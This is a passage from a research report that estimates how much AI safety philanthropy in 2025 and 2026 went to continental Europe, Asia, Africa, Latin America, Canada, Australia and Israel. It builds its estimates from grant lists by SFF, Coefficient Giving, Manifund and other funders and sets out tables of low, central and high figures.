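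Another possible explanation for the zero is that an average evaluator has less reason to add money to a group that a track has already funded well. A general reluctance to fund work abroad doesn't explain it, since the same simulated evaluator recommended $116,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub and $87,000 for the ILINA Program in Kenya.

### Countries and kinds of work

The two tables below combine SFF's 2025 recommendations, all the Coefficient grants in the first table and SaferAI's $100,000 through Manifund. They give the most inclusive count for 2025, so some of the money may belong to 2024 or 2026.

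| Country | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium or Germany (Talos Network) | $1,955,000 | 28% |
| Switzerland | $1,861,000 | 27% |
| Germany, without Talos | $1,251,000 | 18% |
| Czechia | $949,000 | 14% |
| Netherlands | $429,000 | 6% |
| France | $411,000 | 6% |
| Hungary | $22,000 | under 1% |
| Not established (ML4Good) | $140,000 | 2% |
| Total | $7,019,000 | |

This ranking depends on only a few grants. If Talos counts as German, Germany has 46% of the money. If the Simon Institute's Coefficient grant dates from 2024, Switzerland drops from $1.86 million to $400,000, just below France. The figures for Czechia, the Netherlands and France are a little more reliable because most of that money comes from SFF's list, which includes dates, though it is unclear where several Czech and Dutch groups are based.

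| Kind of work | Amount | Share | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | $2,952,000 | 42% | Simon Institute, SaferAI, AI Standards Lab |
| Training | $2,203,000 | 31% | Talos Network, ML4Good |
| Technical research | $1,706,000 | 24% | ELLIS Institute, Prague research group |
| Unclear | $158,000 | 2% | Live Theory, Amplifying AI Safety |

This classification gives each group a single category, although SaferAI also does technical research. Policy includes OAISIS, which helps people inside AI companies raise concerns. Talos trains people specifically for policy, and adding its money to the policy row would bring that row to 70%.

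The two large funders paid for different things. Coefficient supplied 96% of the training money. Of SFF's European funding, 59% went to policy groups, 30% to the Prague research group and only 4% to training. The emphasis on policy fits the region, since the EU is putting its AI Act into force and needs people who understand advanced models. The emphasis may also reflect gaps in the data. Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, and if a few more of those went to European laboratories, the technical figure could easily double.

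### SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund first estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* set aside $14 million to $28 million of this for the main round. With Moskovitz as a second donor, that round reached $63.64 million, more than twice its upper estimate.

The 2026 recommendation for the Prague research group is $1.58 million, including the matching pledge, which is more than SFF and Lightspeed together recommended for it in the previous four years. Its share of the round rose only slightly, from 2.1% in 2025 to 2.5%, so most of the increase came from the larger budget. Even without Moskovitz's money, the group would have received more than in 2025.

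This money counts toward the region only under the operating-base rule, because the payee is Epistea US. Tallinn University of Technology adds $30,000 if its mathematics conference counts as AI safety. These are only the clearest European cases, and a regional total would require assigning a country to every other recipient in the round.

SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, each worth $2 million to $4 million, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Grants from those rounds to European groups would raise SFF's spending in the region, but few would count as AI safety.

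### A range for 2025

The range for 2025 depends on how many of the doubtful grants one accepts.

| Estimate | SFF | Coefficient | Manifund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.11 million | $0.46 million | none | $1.6 million |
| Middle | $2.34 million | $1.95 million | none | $4.3 million |
| High | $2.34 million | $4.58 million | $0.10 million | $7.0 million |

The low estimate counts only SFF recipients with a clear European base, excludes matching pledges, and includes only the Coefficient entry with a confirmed date. The middle estimate counts SFF's recommendations in full and adds the larger Talos entry, which fits Talos's need for new money from January 2025. The high estimate adds every other grant that could belong to the year. All three count multi-year grants in full. Counting half of the Simon Institute's two-year grant would lower the high estimate to $6.3 million.

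The true figure could be well above $7.0 million, because these estimates cover only a small part of what the largest funder, Coefficient, gave. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 public Coefficient grants in 2025 worth about $400 million, and Coefficient gave an unknown amount more in unpublished grants. If 1.7% to 2.2% of the public money went to continental Europe, as in the sample of grants from early 2025, Coefficient alone would have given the region $6.6 million to $8.6 million. With SFF's $2.34 million, the total would be about $9 million to $11 million. The small sample makes this a weak estimate, but it suggests the middle figure of $4.3 million is too low.

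The estimates also leave out several other funders. The bulletin's rough figures for 2025 are $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures, and $10 million each from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Each 1% of that $110 million that went to continental Europe would add $1.1 million. Macroscopic is the most important omission after Longview, since it gave almost as much as SFF. Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants averaging about $370,000, so even one of average size to a European university would be larger than most of the SFF recommendations for the region. The estimates also omit the privately financed part of the AI Safety Fund's grants and LTFF's grants to individuals. LTFF gave only about $3 million to all countries that year, so its omission can't change the regional total by much.

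## 2025 and 2026: Asia, Africa, Latin America and other regions

Public records show about $705,000 of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 for Asia, Africa and Latin America together, not counting Israel (own calculation). All of it was for the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the ILINA Program in Kenya. Grants with no clear date or country could raise the total to about $2.2 million. Canada, Australia and Israel, which together have about 1% of the world's population, were to get about $1.3 million. In 2026 SFF recommended $2.2 million for groups in Asia and Africa, but the groups can claim almost half of it only if they find other donors.

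### Asia

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Funder and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | $336,000 | SFF, 2025 | General support |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | $970,000 | SFF, 2026 | General support |
| Neo Research | Singapore, probably | $667,000 | SFF, 2026 | General support |
| AI Governance Exchange | Not established | $12,000 | Manifund regrantor, April 2025 | Seed funding, with a focus on China |
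| A conference presenter | Not established | $600 | Manifund regrantor, April 2025 | Poster at a Tokyo AI safety conference |
| A conference participant | China | $502 | Manifund regrantor, April 2026 | Travel to a conference on controlling AI |

The total for Asia is $336,000 in 2025, or $349,000 with the two doubtful Manifund grants, and $1.64 million in 2026. The 2026 total includes Neo Research, which may not be in Asia. Its payee is the Singapore hub's company, which suggests that it works in Singapore, but the hub could be the fiscal sponsor for a group elsewhere. Without Neo Research, the 2026 total is $970,000.

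The hub's recommendation almost tripled from 2025 to 2026, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $496,000 of the 2026 amount as a matching pledge. The part without a matching condition rose from $300,000 to $474,000.

#### Japan

Japan has an active AI safety community that has received almost no grants. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a post by Koskinen, reports that people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and that only very small requests for event venues succeeded. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and is asking for money, so the post is not a neutral source. But its account of the applications fits the public lists, where the only entry clearly connected with Japan is the $600 for a poster.

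Volunteers run most of the Japanese groups, which held about 80 events in a year. They started an international conference in 2023, but it moved to Oxford in 2026, partly because Tokyo had no funded organisations that could keep it there. A grant for that conference would now probably count as going to the United Kingdom.

Koskinen estimates that Japanese groups need another $2.1 million and could hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. At the post's figure of $60,000 per employee, 45 people would cost $2.7 million for a full year, so the estimate seems to assume some other income, lower pay or hiring spread over the year. The post's figure for a junior researcher in the United States is $105,000 to $140,000, so the same grant should pay for about twice as many people in Japan.

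The length of grants may also matter. Past research grants usually covered only six to twelve months, which some researchers found too insecure compared with an ordinary job. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field.

The Japanese government has much more money for AI safety. Its AI Safety Institute got ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in a supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year. That is government spending, so it doesn't count as philanthropy, and the institute has no grant programme that local nonprofits could apply to.

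SFF's 2026 list also includes $319,000 for Tara Research, paid to a Dutch foundation. A training programme called TARA has a branch in Tokyo, but the similar name doesn't show that the two are connected. The table leaves this grant out.

#### China and the Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum is an American organisation that brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss the risks of advanced AI. SFF recommended $580,000 for it in 2024, and the fund's Initiative Committee gave another $500,000 that year for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the forum's series of meetings. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* also lists two undated Open Philanthropy grants for AI policy work, totalling $1,167,513.

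These grants come to $2.25 million, more than six times the 2025 total for Asia. All of the money counts as American by both legal recipient and operating base. Much of it would count as Chinese under the target rule, which assigns a grant to the country it is meant to affect. Some of it may be spent in China, for example on venues. If a tenth were, that would be about $225,000, compared with the $502 travel grant that is the only money identified for someone in China.

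The same issue arises with the Oxford China Policy Lab. Its SFF recommendation rose from $719,000 in 2025 to $1.60 million in 2026, almost as much as the combined recommendations for the two Singapore recipients. Funders are willing to pay for work on China, but most of the researchers they fund are outside China.

SFF's rule against funding organisations in countries considered adversarial to the United States probably explains part of this. If China counts as adversarial, no Chinese organisation could appear in SFF's lists. Other funders may have no such rule but may keep Chinese grantees' names private to protect the grantees.

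#### India, South Korea and Taiwan

No AI safety grant dated 2025 or 2026 has been identified for India, South Korea or Taiwan. In India's case, this is unlikely to be because funders are generally unable to support work there. Good Ventures records $282,000 in June 2025 for public health surveys in India, almost as much as the Singapore hub was to get from SFF that year.

### Africa

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Funder and date | Purpose |
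|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Kenya | $369,000 | SFF, 2025 | General support |
| ILINA Program | Kenya | $580,000 | SFF, 2026 | General support |
| AI Safety South Africa | South Africa | $117,000 | Open Philanthropy, year not established | General support |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | South Africa | $30,000 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, year not established | Fellowship in Cape Town |
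| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | South Africa | $100,000 pledge | Cooperative AI Foundation, year not established | Fellowship in Cape Town |
| Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) | Not established | $325,000 | SFF, 2025 | General support |
| Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) | Not established | $121,000 | SFF, 2026 | General support |

The only 2025 funding that certainly counts as African is ILINA's $369,000. Including the South African grants would raise the total to $616,000, and including CASA as well would raise it to $941,000. It is unclear whether CASA should count, because it deals partly with Africa's role in AI safety but may work from another continent, and its funding is paid to the American charity Rethink Priorities. For 2026 the total is $580,000, or $701,000 with CASA.

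#### ILINA's larger but less certain grant

ILINA trains Africans to do AI safety research and supports their work. More than half of its 2025 funding came from a $210,000 speculation grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded before the round ended.

ILINA's 2026 recommendation is 57% larger, at $580,000, but $459,000 of that is a matching pledge. The unconditional part fell by two thirds, from $369,000 to $121,000. The amount ILINA would have to raise from other donors to claim the full pledge depends on the matching rate, which recipients could set anywhere from 0.25 to 4 in 2025. It would need $459,000 at a rate of 1, about $115,000 at 4, and about $1.84 million at 0.25.

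In 2025, applicants who accepted this risk by agreeing to take some or all of their money as a pledge got a boost in the S-Process, because the software counted the outside money a pledge would attract. If the 2026 round worked the same way, ILINA may have been offered more in total because it accepted less certain money.

#### South Africa and Nigeria

Much of the information about South Africa comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising appeal for the programme in Cape Town. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows and an international network of researchers connected to the city. The Cooperative AI Foundation promised $100,000 if the organisers raised another $35,000, though it was likely to waive that condition. They already had $30,000, so they may have needed only $5,000 more.

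Some fellows may come from other continents and take some of their stipends home. Under the operating-base rule, the whole programme still counts as South African because the fellows work there.

fundsforNGOs' *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa’s AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub* (2025) describes another project in the city, at the University of Cape Town. The hub is part of a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Development, which is probably financed by government aid, so the totals leave it out. If private donors do pay for some of it, the African figure is too low.

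AI Safety Nigeria is a group trying to link African researchers with the field elsewhere. No public grant has been identified to it or to any other African group outside Kenya and South Africa.

#### The rise from 2025 to 2026

SFF's recommendations for the Singapore groups and ILINA rose from $705,000 to $2,217,000. Whether their share of the round also rose depends on how one treats matching pledges and the arrival of Dustin Moskovitz as a second donor (own calculation):

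| Share for Asia and Africa | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2026, Tallinn's money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With matching pledges | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Without matching pledges | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |

Moskovitz put about $29 million into the 2026 round but gave nothing to the Singapore hub, Neo Research or ILINA. His money therefore lowered Asia and Africa's share of the round without reducing the amount they received. Tallinn's own giving shifted towards the two continents on either measure. Moskovitz may have had practical reasons for giving the three groups nothing, such as expecting Coefficient Giving to consider them.

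Pledges also make up 48% of the money recommended for the three recipients, compared with 26% of all Tallinn's money in the round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no 2025 money from its Freedom Track for the Singapore hub or ILINA, although that track supplied more than half of the recommendations for continental Europe. The two groups got 56% of their money from the Main Track and most of the rest from the simulated average evaluator. Because their support is broader, they may be less exposed than the European groups to a change of evaluators.

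### Latin America

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Funder and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Argentina | Argentina | $77,000 | Open Philanthropy, year not established | Student scholarships |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Not established | $212,510 over two years | Open Philanthropy, probably 2024 | AI Risk Explorer website |
| Tlön | Not established | $653,072 | Open Philanthropy, year not established | Translation |

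No grant in the table can be confirmed as both made in 2025 or 2026 and for a group in Latin America. The total for 2025 is therefore between $0 and $943,000, and it reaches the upper figure only if every grant with a doubtful date or location was made in 2025 to a group in the region. No 2026 grant has been identified.

Argentina has the clearest case of funding in these regions. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* records $77,000 for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, where Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé were to pair students with established researchers. There is little doubt about where the money goes, because it pays people at a named university. But the grant may well date from before 2025.

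The Observatorio, whose AI Risk Explorer website is for policymakers and researchers, is harder to assign to a region. Open Philanthropy's grant record doesn't say where the Observatorio is registered or where its staff work, and neither has been established from other sources. If it is registered in Spain and its staff are in Latin America, the legal-recipient rule would assign it to Europe and the operating-base rule would assign it to Latin America. If the staff are spread over several countries, dividing the money among them would require payroll data.

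If Open Philanthropy made the two-year grant in late 2024, none of it counts as new money in 2025, but the Observatorio would have spent about $106,000 that year.

The largest and most doubtful of the three is Open Philanthropy's support for Tlön to translate and distribute material on AI safety, other global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Tlön shares its name with an imaginary world in a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which is weak evidence of a link with Argentina. The translators may live in several countries, and some of the material isn't about AI.

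No public AI safety grant for 2025 or 2026 has been identified in Brazil, Mexico or Chile. Open Philanthropy has given much more to other causes in the region. It gave Sinergia Animal $3.3 million over two years for farm animal welfare in Latin America and Southeast Asia, about three and a half times the highest AI safety figure for Latin America.

### Canada, Australia and Israel

Much of the money that goes outside the United States, Britain and continental Europe goes to a few wealthy countries, so the table lists them separately. They are Canada, Australia and Israel, plus New Zealand, which receives a small amount.

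| Recipient | Country | Amount | Funder and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | Canada | $2,000,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy, date not established | AI safety research |
| Team at Waterloo and Carleton universities | Canada | $412,500 over two years | Coefficient Giving, announced December 2025 | Safer AI agents |
| University of Toronto | Canada | $50,500 | SFF, 2025 | Language research group |
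| Good Ancestors | Australia | $580,236 over two years | Open Philanthropy, probably early 2025 | Policy advocacy |
| Good Ancestors | Australia | $532,000 | SFF, 2026 | General support |
| Lyptus Research | Australia | $150,000 | Manifund regrantor, April 2026 | Bridge funding |
| Travel to a national AI safety conference | New Zealand | About $5,000 | Manifund regrantor, May 2026 | Travel grants |
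| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | Israel, probably | $140,000 | SFF, 2025 | General support |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Israel | $82,000 | SFF, 2025 | General support |

#### Canada

The Canadian total for 2025 is either about $0.5 million or about $2.5 million, depending on whether Open Philanthropy made its $2 million grant to Mila, the Montreal institute, in 2024 or 2025. The grant is listed with others from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. If it was made in 2025, it is larger than everything else identified that year for the countries and regions in this section.

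The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced the money for the Waterloo and Carleton team, which wants to make AI agents safer and more reliable. Grants like this are easier to find than most because large universities have press offices that publicize them. A small group in Lagos or Lima might never announce its grants. Canada's lead over those places may therefore be slightly exaggerated, though a difference in publicity can't account for millions of dollars.

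#### Australia

Good Ancestors, which campaigns for Australian policies to reduce catastrophic risks, received support from two funders, SFF and Coefficient Giving, but probably from one main donor. Moskovitz provides $521,000 of its 2026 SFF recommendation, and his foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows how one person's judgement can matter for a new group. A single regrantor, Joel Becker, provided all $150,000 for Lyptus Research, an early-stage research group in Sydney. Lyptus was one of the largest projects in the programme, which gave $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. The programme gave only about $1,100 to people clearly travelling from China or presenting in Tokyo, and nothing to any project identified in Africa or Latin America.

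Australia's figures exclude Timaeus, which has had some of its staff there. Timaeus received $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy around the beginning of 2025, and SFF recommended another $276,000 that year. Counting a third of the two amounts as Australian would add $611,000 and more than double the country's total for 2025.

#### Israel

SFF recommended $82,000 for ALTER in 2025. ALTER had already received $60,000 of that as a speculation grant, and the other $22,000 was a matching pledge, so the full evaluation added no unconditional money. Neither Israeli recipient is on SFF's 2026 list, but they may not have applied or may have found money elsewhere.

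### A range for 2025

The low estimate counts only grants with a clear date and location, and excludes matching pledges. The middle estimate adds the pledges, the probable Israeli grant and the first Good Ancestors grant. The high estimate includes everything that could belong to the year and location, except a share of Timaeus. All three count multi-year grants in full.

| Region or country | Low | Middle | High |
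|---|---|---|---|
| Asia without Israel | $300,000 | $336,000 | $349,000 |
| Africa | $369,000 | $369,000 | $941,000 |
| Latin America | none | none | $943,000 |
| Canada | $438,000 | $463,000 | $2,463,000 |
| Australia | none | $580,000 | $580,000 |
| Israel | $60,000 | $222,000 | $222,000 |
| Total | $1,167,000 | $1,970,000 | $5,498,000 |

Canada, Australia and Israel account for 64% of the middle estimate and 59% of the high one. Leaving them out reduces the middle total from $1.97 million to $705,000. Including them in a general "rest of the world" figure would make it look as though a lot of money was reaching Asia, Africa and Latin America.

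The range for Asia is narrow because nearly all the known money comes from SFF, whose list is complete and includes dates. This doesn't make the figure more reliable than the others, since Coefficient Giving could have made several grants in Asia that would put the true figure well above $349,000.

### Few grants or hidden grants

Two samples from Coefficient's lists give some idea of how many grants might be missing. One is a run of 25 AI grants from about December 2024 to March 2025, and the other is 16 grants from June 2025 listed in Good Ventures' database under AI risk or global catastrophic risks. Together they are worth about $83.9 million, excluding one grant with no published amount, and none of the recipients is known to be based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

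If these 41 grants were a random sample, finding none in the three regions would still be consistent with up to about 7% of Coefficient's AI grants going there (at 95% confidence), or 16 of its 226 public grants in 2025. The sample isn't random, so this is only a rough guide, but a dozen or more grants could have been missed. Even small grants would matter, because giving Asia 0.1% of Coefficient's roughly $400 million in public AI grants would be $400,000, more than the whole total identified for Asia.

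The June sample also affects the previous section's figures for continental Europe. It includes $20,000 for ETH Zürich and $954,911 for ML4Good, whose country is unconfirmed. Counting both as European would raise the region's high estimate for 2025 from $7.0 million to $8.0 million.

Even a complete list of grants would miss some support for people in these regions. The June sample includes $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses. Its students may be in India, Nigeria or Brazil, but the whole grant is counted where BlueDot is based. Similarly, a Chilean researcher's stipend for a fellowship in London or Berkeley appears only as part of the host programme's budget. Some of LTFF's 2025 grants to individuals could also have gone to people in these regions.

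The lists also leave out unsuccessful applications, so they don't show whether a country with no grants had any applicants. Granted AI, a website that summarises funding opportunities, reports that over 95% of SFF applicants automatically receive the speculation grant needed to enter the round, so any groups in Brazil or South Korea that applied probably reached the evaluators and got nothing. Groups that didn't apply may not have known about the fund, or may have lacked the incorporated body that its rules require.

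Japan is the only country in Asia, Africa or Latin America for which applicants' accounts help show how much funding arrived. They describe 20 to 25 applications with almost no success, which is good reason to think that very little money arrived, though Koskinen had spoken to only about a third of the local community. Without similar evidence for India, South Korea, Taiwan, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and Chile, the lack of identified grants could mean either that funders gave nothing or that their grants are hard to trace.

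## A combined estimate for 2025

About 3% of the AI safety philanthropy counted for 2025, or $17.4 million of $573 million, went outside the United States and the United Kingdom (own calculation). Under other defensible assumptions, the share ranges from 1.5% to 7.5%. The range is wide because Coefficient Giving supplied 71% of the money, and the best evidence on where its grants went is a sample of 48 of them.

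### What each funder gave

Most of the totals below come from the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It puts Coefficient's public grants at $409 million, up from $400 million in the earlier edition, because Coefficient keeps publishing back-dated grants. It also raises the estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund from $10 million to about $15 million and lowers the one for LTFF from $3 million to $1.2 million.

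| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Part of all the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409.3 million | 232 | 71.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | | 10.5% |
| SFF | $34.3 million | 88 | 6.0% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | | 5.2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | | 2.6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | 1.7% |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.1 million | 8 | 1.2% |
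| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 projects | 1.0% |
| LTFF | $1.2 million | 20 | 0.2% |
| Total | $572.8 million | | |

Some of these figures are rough. Coefficient's total includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that money Coefficient's share falls to 66%. Longview directed over $75 million to all causes, of which the bulletin attributes $60 million to AI safety. The combined total also leaves out undisclosed grants and counts some money twice, such as the $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund.

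### The formula and the largest unknown

The combined share is an average of the funders' shares, weighted by how much each gave:

share = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ

Here q is a funder's share of all the money, and s is the share of its own money that it sent outside the US and the UK. SFF has the best records, but its q is only 0.06, so if its s is 10%, it adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the combined share. Each percentage point in Coefficient's s adds 0.7 of a point, so an error of one point there would change the combined share by more than SFF's whole contribution.

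Coefficient's share has to be estimated from a sample. The sample combines the two lists used earlier, 25 grants from around the start of 2025 and 16 from June, with seven grants from March to May in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. The combined sample is worth $94.2 million. One of the seven is new money for continental Europe, a $326,630 grant to the Czech charity Epistea for an AI safety conference.

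Four grants in the sample, worth 1.5% of the money, clearly went outside the US and the UK. They went to Epistea, Talos Network (under its old name), Good Ancestors in Australia and ETH Zürich. Including two grants to ML4Good, the bootcamp organiser whose country is unconfirmed, would raise the share to 2.6%.

A high estimate includes the doubtful cases: $227,000 for the career advice organization Successif, half of the $1.69 million for the PIBBSS fellowship, and a third of the $1.56 million for Timaeus. Adding these and another $2 million, in case the sample missed a grant like Mila's, would raise Coefficient's share to 6.3%.

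The Coefficient grants identified abroad, in any region, that could belong to 2025 provide a partial check on the central figure. They add up to $9.9 million, or 2.4% of Coefficient's public total. That is close to 2.6%, but the agreement is partly luck, because several of those grants may date from 2024 or 2026 and other foreign grants have surely gone unnoticed.

A single grant, $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, makes up 27% of the money in the sample. Without it, the central share would be 3.6%.

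### Low, central and high

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving ($409.3 million) | 1.5% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| SFF ($34.3 million) | 7.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| All other funders ($129.2 million) | 0% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Money outside the US and UK | $8.6 million | $17.4 million | $42.9 million |
| Combined share | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

SFF's low figure includes only recipients clearly based abroad, and its high figure adds all the money for three groups that work across borders. There is almost no evidence of how much the other seven funders sent abroad. The low estimate assumes they sent nothing, which is certainly too low. The central estimate applies Coefficient's share to them, and the high estimate applies roughly SFF's.

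Better records from those funders would be of limited help. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database, run by Manifund, that covers more than 700 funders and fills gaps with estimates. It breaks money down by organisation, funder and cause, but not by country. The database itemises only 9% of the money it records for the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

The central estimate depends a good deal on whether ML4Good counts as British. If it does, Coefficient's foreign share would fall to 1.5% and the combined share would fall from 3.0% to 2.0%. Reducing SFF's foreign share from 9.8% to almost nothing would lower the combined share by only 0.6 points.

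#### A fund missing from the total

The Astralis Foundation could change this estimate more than any of the smaller funders in the table. It is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, and it funds AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and similar work in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, so both received more than the amounts given earlier.

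Astralis publishes no annual totals. According to a job advertisement cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year at an even pace. If it deployed that much in 2025 and half went outside the United States and Britain, the central estimate of the share would rise from 3.0% to 4.6%. However, some of that money may have come from funders already in the table, and Astralis's European grants may include British ones.

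The estimate also omits the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin. The foundation has made grants since 2023, including to Safe AI Germany, but the amounts are not public.

### The estimate by region

| Region | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | $5.3 million | $13.1 million | $24 million |
| Canada | $0.4 million | | $2.5 million |
| Australia | $0 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
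| Israel | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Asia without Israel | $0.3 million | | |
| Africa | $0.4 million | | |
| Latin America | $0 | | |
| Asia, Africa and Latin America together | $0.7 million | | $6.8 million |

An empty cell means that no figure is defensible. The rows do not add up to the combined estimate because most count only named grants, while the combined estimate also allows for unidentified grants.

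Continental Europe has enough grants in the Coefficient sample for a rough projection. The low figure applies the clear cases' 0.9% share to Coefficient's total and adds SFF's clear cases. Counting ML4Good as European raises Coefficient's share to 2.0%. The central figure uses that share for Coefficient and the other funders, and also includes SFF's doubtful groups. It is three times the earlier middle estimate of $4.3 million, which covered only named grants. The high figure assumes 3.1% for Coefficient and 7% for the others.

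The figures for Canada, Australia and Israel are sums of named grants. Canada has no central figure because the date of Mila's $2 million grant is unknown, and the midpoint of the two possible totals would match neither. Australia's high figure includes a third of the money for Timaeus. Its low figure is zero only because the date of the Good Ancestors grant is unconfirmed.

For Asia, Africa and Latin America, the low figures again come from named grants. The high figure comes from repeating the earlier calculation of how many grants a sample could miss, this time with 48 grants instead of 41. The upper limit is now about 6% of Coefficient's grants, or 14 of 232. The six foreign grants in the sample, counting ML4Good's two, average $414,000. Fourteen grants of that size would total $5.8 million, and adding SFF's grants for Singapore, Kenya and the Centre for AI Security and Access brings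 the total to $6.8 million. There is no evidence that the true figure is close to that. But a central estimate would require guessing how many grants are missing, and one or two large ones could double it.

### Why $573 million can't be compared with $111 million

Stephen McAleese estimated the 2024 total at $111 million in an overview of AI safety funding compiled from public grant databases. The 2025 total of $573 million is about five times as large, mostly because the two totals differ in what they include.

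McAleese's 2024 figure includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, and $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI. Neither is philanthropy as defined here, and together they make up 18% of the total.

McAleese's 2024 list also has no separate entries for Longview, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences or the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together account for $115 million of the 2025 total. Longview was already active in 2024, though it directed less than half as much money as in 2025.

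The largest difference is in the figures for Coefficient. McAleese estimated its 2024 giving at $63.6 million, using grants selected from its public database. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By its own count, Coefficient's giving roughly doubled, but comparing McAleese's figure for 2024 with the bulletin's $409 million for 2025 would make it appear to have grown more than sixfold.

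The SFF figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. McAleese counted only the $13.2 million that SFF gave to AI safety in its 2024 round, while the bulletin counts SFF's 2025 giving for every cause. SFF's main-round recommendations across all causes grew from $19.0 million in 2024 to $34.3 million in 2025, an increase of 81%.

### The trend since 2020

No data series covers the whole field consistently from 2020 to 2025, though SFF's rounds come closest. The table counts recommended grants and locates recipients by their operating base throughout.

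| Year and rounds | Recipients abroad | Money abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second round | 1 | $0.02 million | 0.4% |
| 2021, both rounds | 1 | $0.20 million | 1.0% |
| 2022, both rounds | 5 | $1.46 million | 8.1% |
| 2023, both rounds with Lightspeed | 11 | $2.53 million | 6.4% |
| 2024, main round | 13 | $1.58 million | 8.3% |
| 2025, main round | 14 | $3.37 million | 9.8% |

The share jumped between 2021 and 2022 and has changed little since. A straight line through the last four shares rises by 0.7 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 0.6 points, so the data are consistent with no trend. The number of recipients has grown more steadily than the money or the share.

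Even for SFF, the direction of the latest change depends on which grants one counts. With the hardware round and the Initiative Committee's grants included, the share abroad in 2024 was 15.9%, mostly because of the $4 million for Mila. SFF's home page gives $35 million for all of 2025, about the same as the main round alone, so SFF can't have made many grants outside that round. Counting all grants, the share abroad therefore fell from about 16% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025.

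Coefficient's record supports a rough trend in total spending, but not a trend in the share that goes abroad. Around May 2024, Open Philanthropy's page for its AI programme showed more than 240 grants and $370 million since the programme began. By about March 2025, it showed more than 310 grants and $450 million. This increase of about $80 million in ten months is far below the pace implied by the $168 million committed in 2024. The page covered only one of the programmes that fund AI safety, and grants often appear online months after approval. The current page, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, shows more than 570 grants, but the name and programme have changed, so it is risky to compare this figure with the earlier ones.

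The foreign share of Coefficient's AI grants was about 2.4% in the 2021 grants examined and 2.6% in the 2025 sample. These figures are too uncertain to show whether the share rose or fell. The dollar amount almost certainly rose, since the foreign grants identified in 2021 came to $1.6 million and 2.6% of $409 million is $10.6 million.

LTFF cannot supply a trend either, because its later reports say much less about where grantees lived. In 2025 it made only 20 grants.

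### Shares by number of grants

The share abroad looks quite different if each grant counts equally (own calculation):

| List | Share by money | Share by number |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient sample, early to mid-2025 | 2.6% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| SFF, 2025 | 9.8% | 15.9% (14 of 88) |
| Manifund regrants, April 2025 to June 2026 | 8.0% | 4.1% (6 of 146) |

Coefficient's six foreign grants in the sample average $414,000, against $2.2 million for its others. SFF's grants average $241,000 abroad and $418,000 in the United States and the United Kingdom. Both funders seem willing to support foreign groups, but less willing to give them as much as established American or British ones. This could be because the foreign groups are younger and asked for less, but the lists don't include the amounts requested.

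Manifund's regrants show the opposite pattern because of one $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research in Sydney, which makes up almost all of the $160,000 that clearly went abroad. The rest was $5,000 for Safe AI Germany and three small travel grants, according to Manifund's index of regrants.

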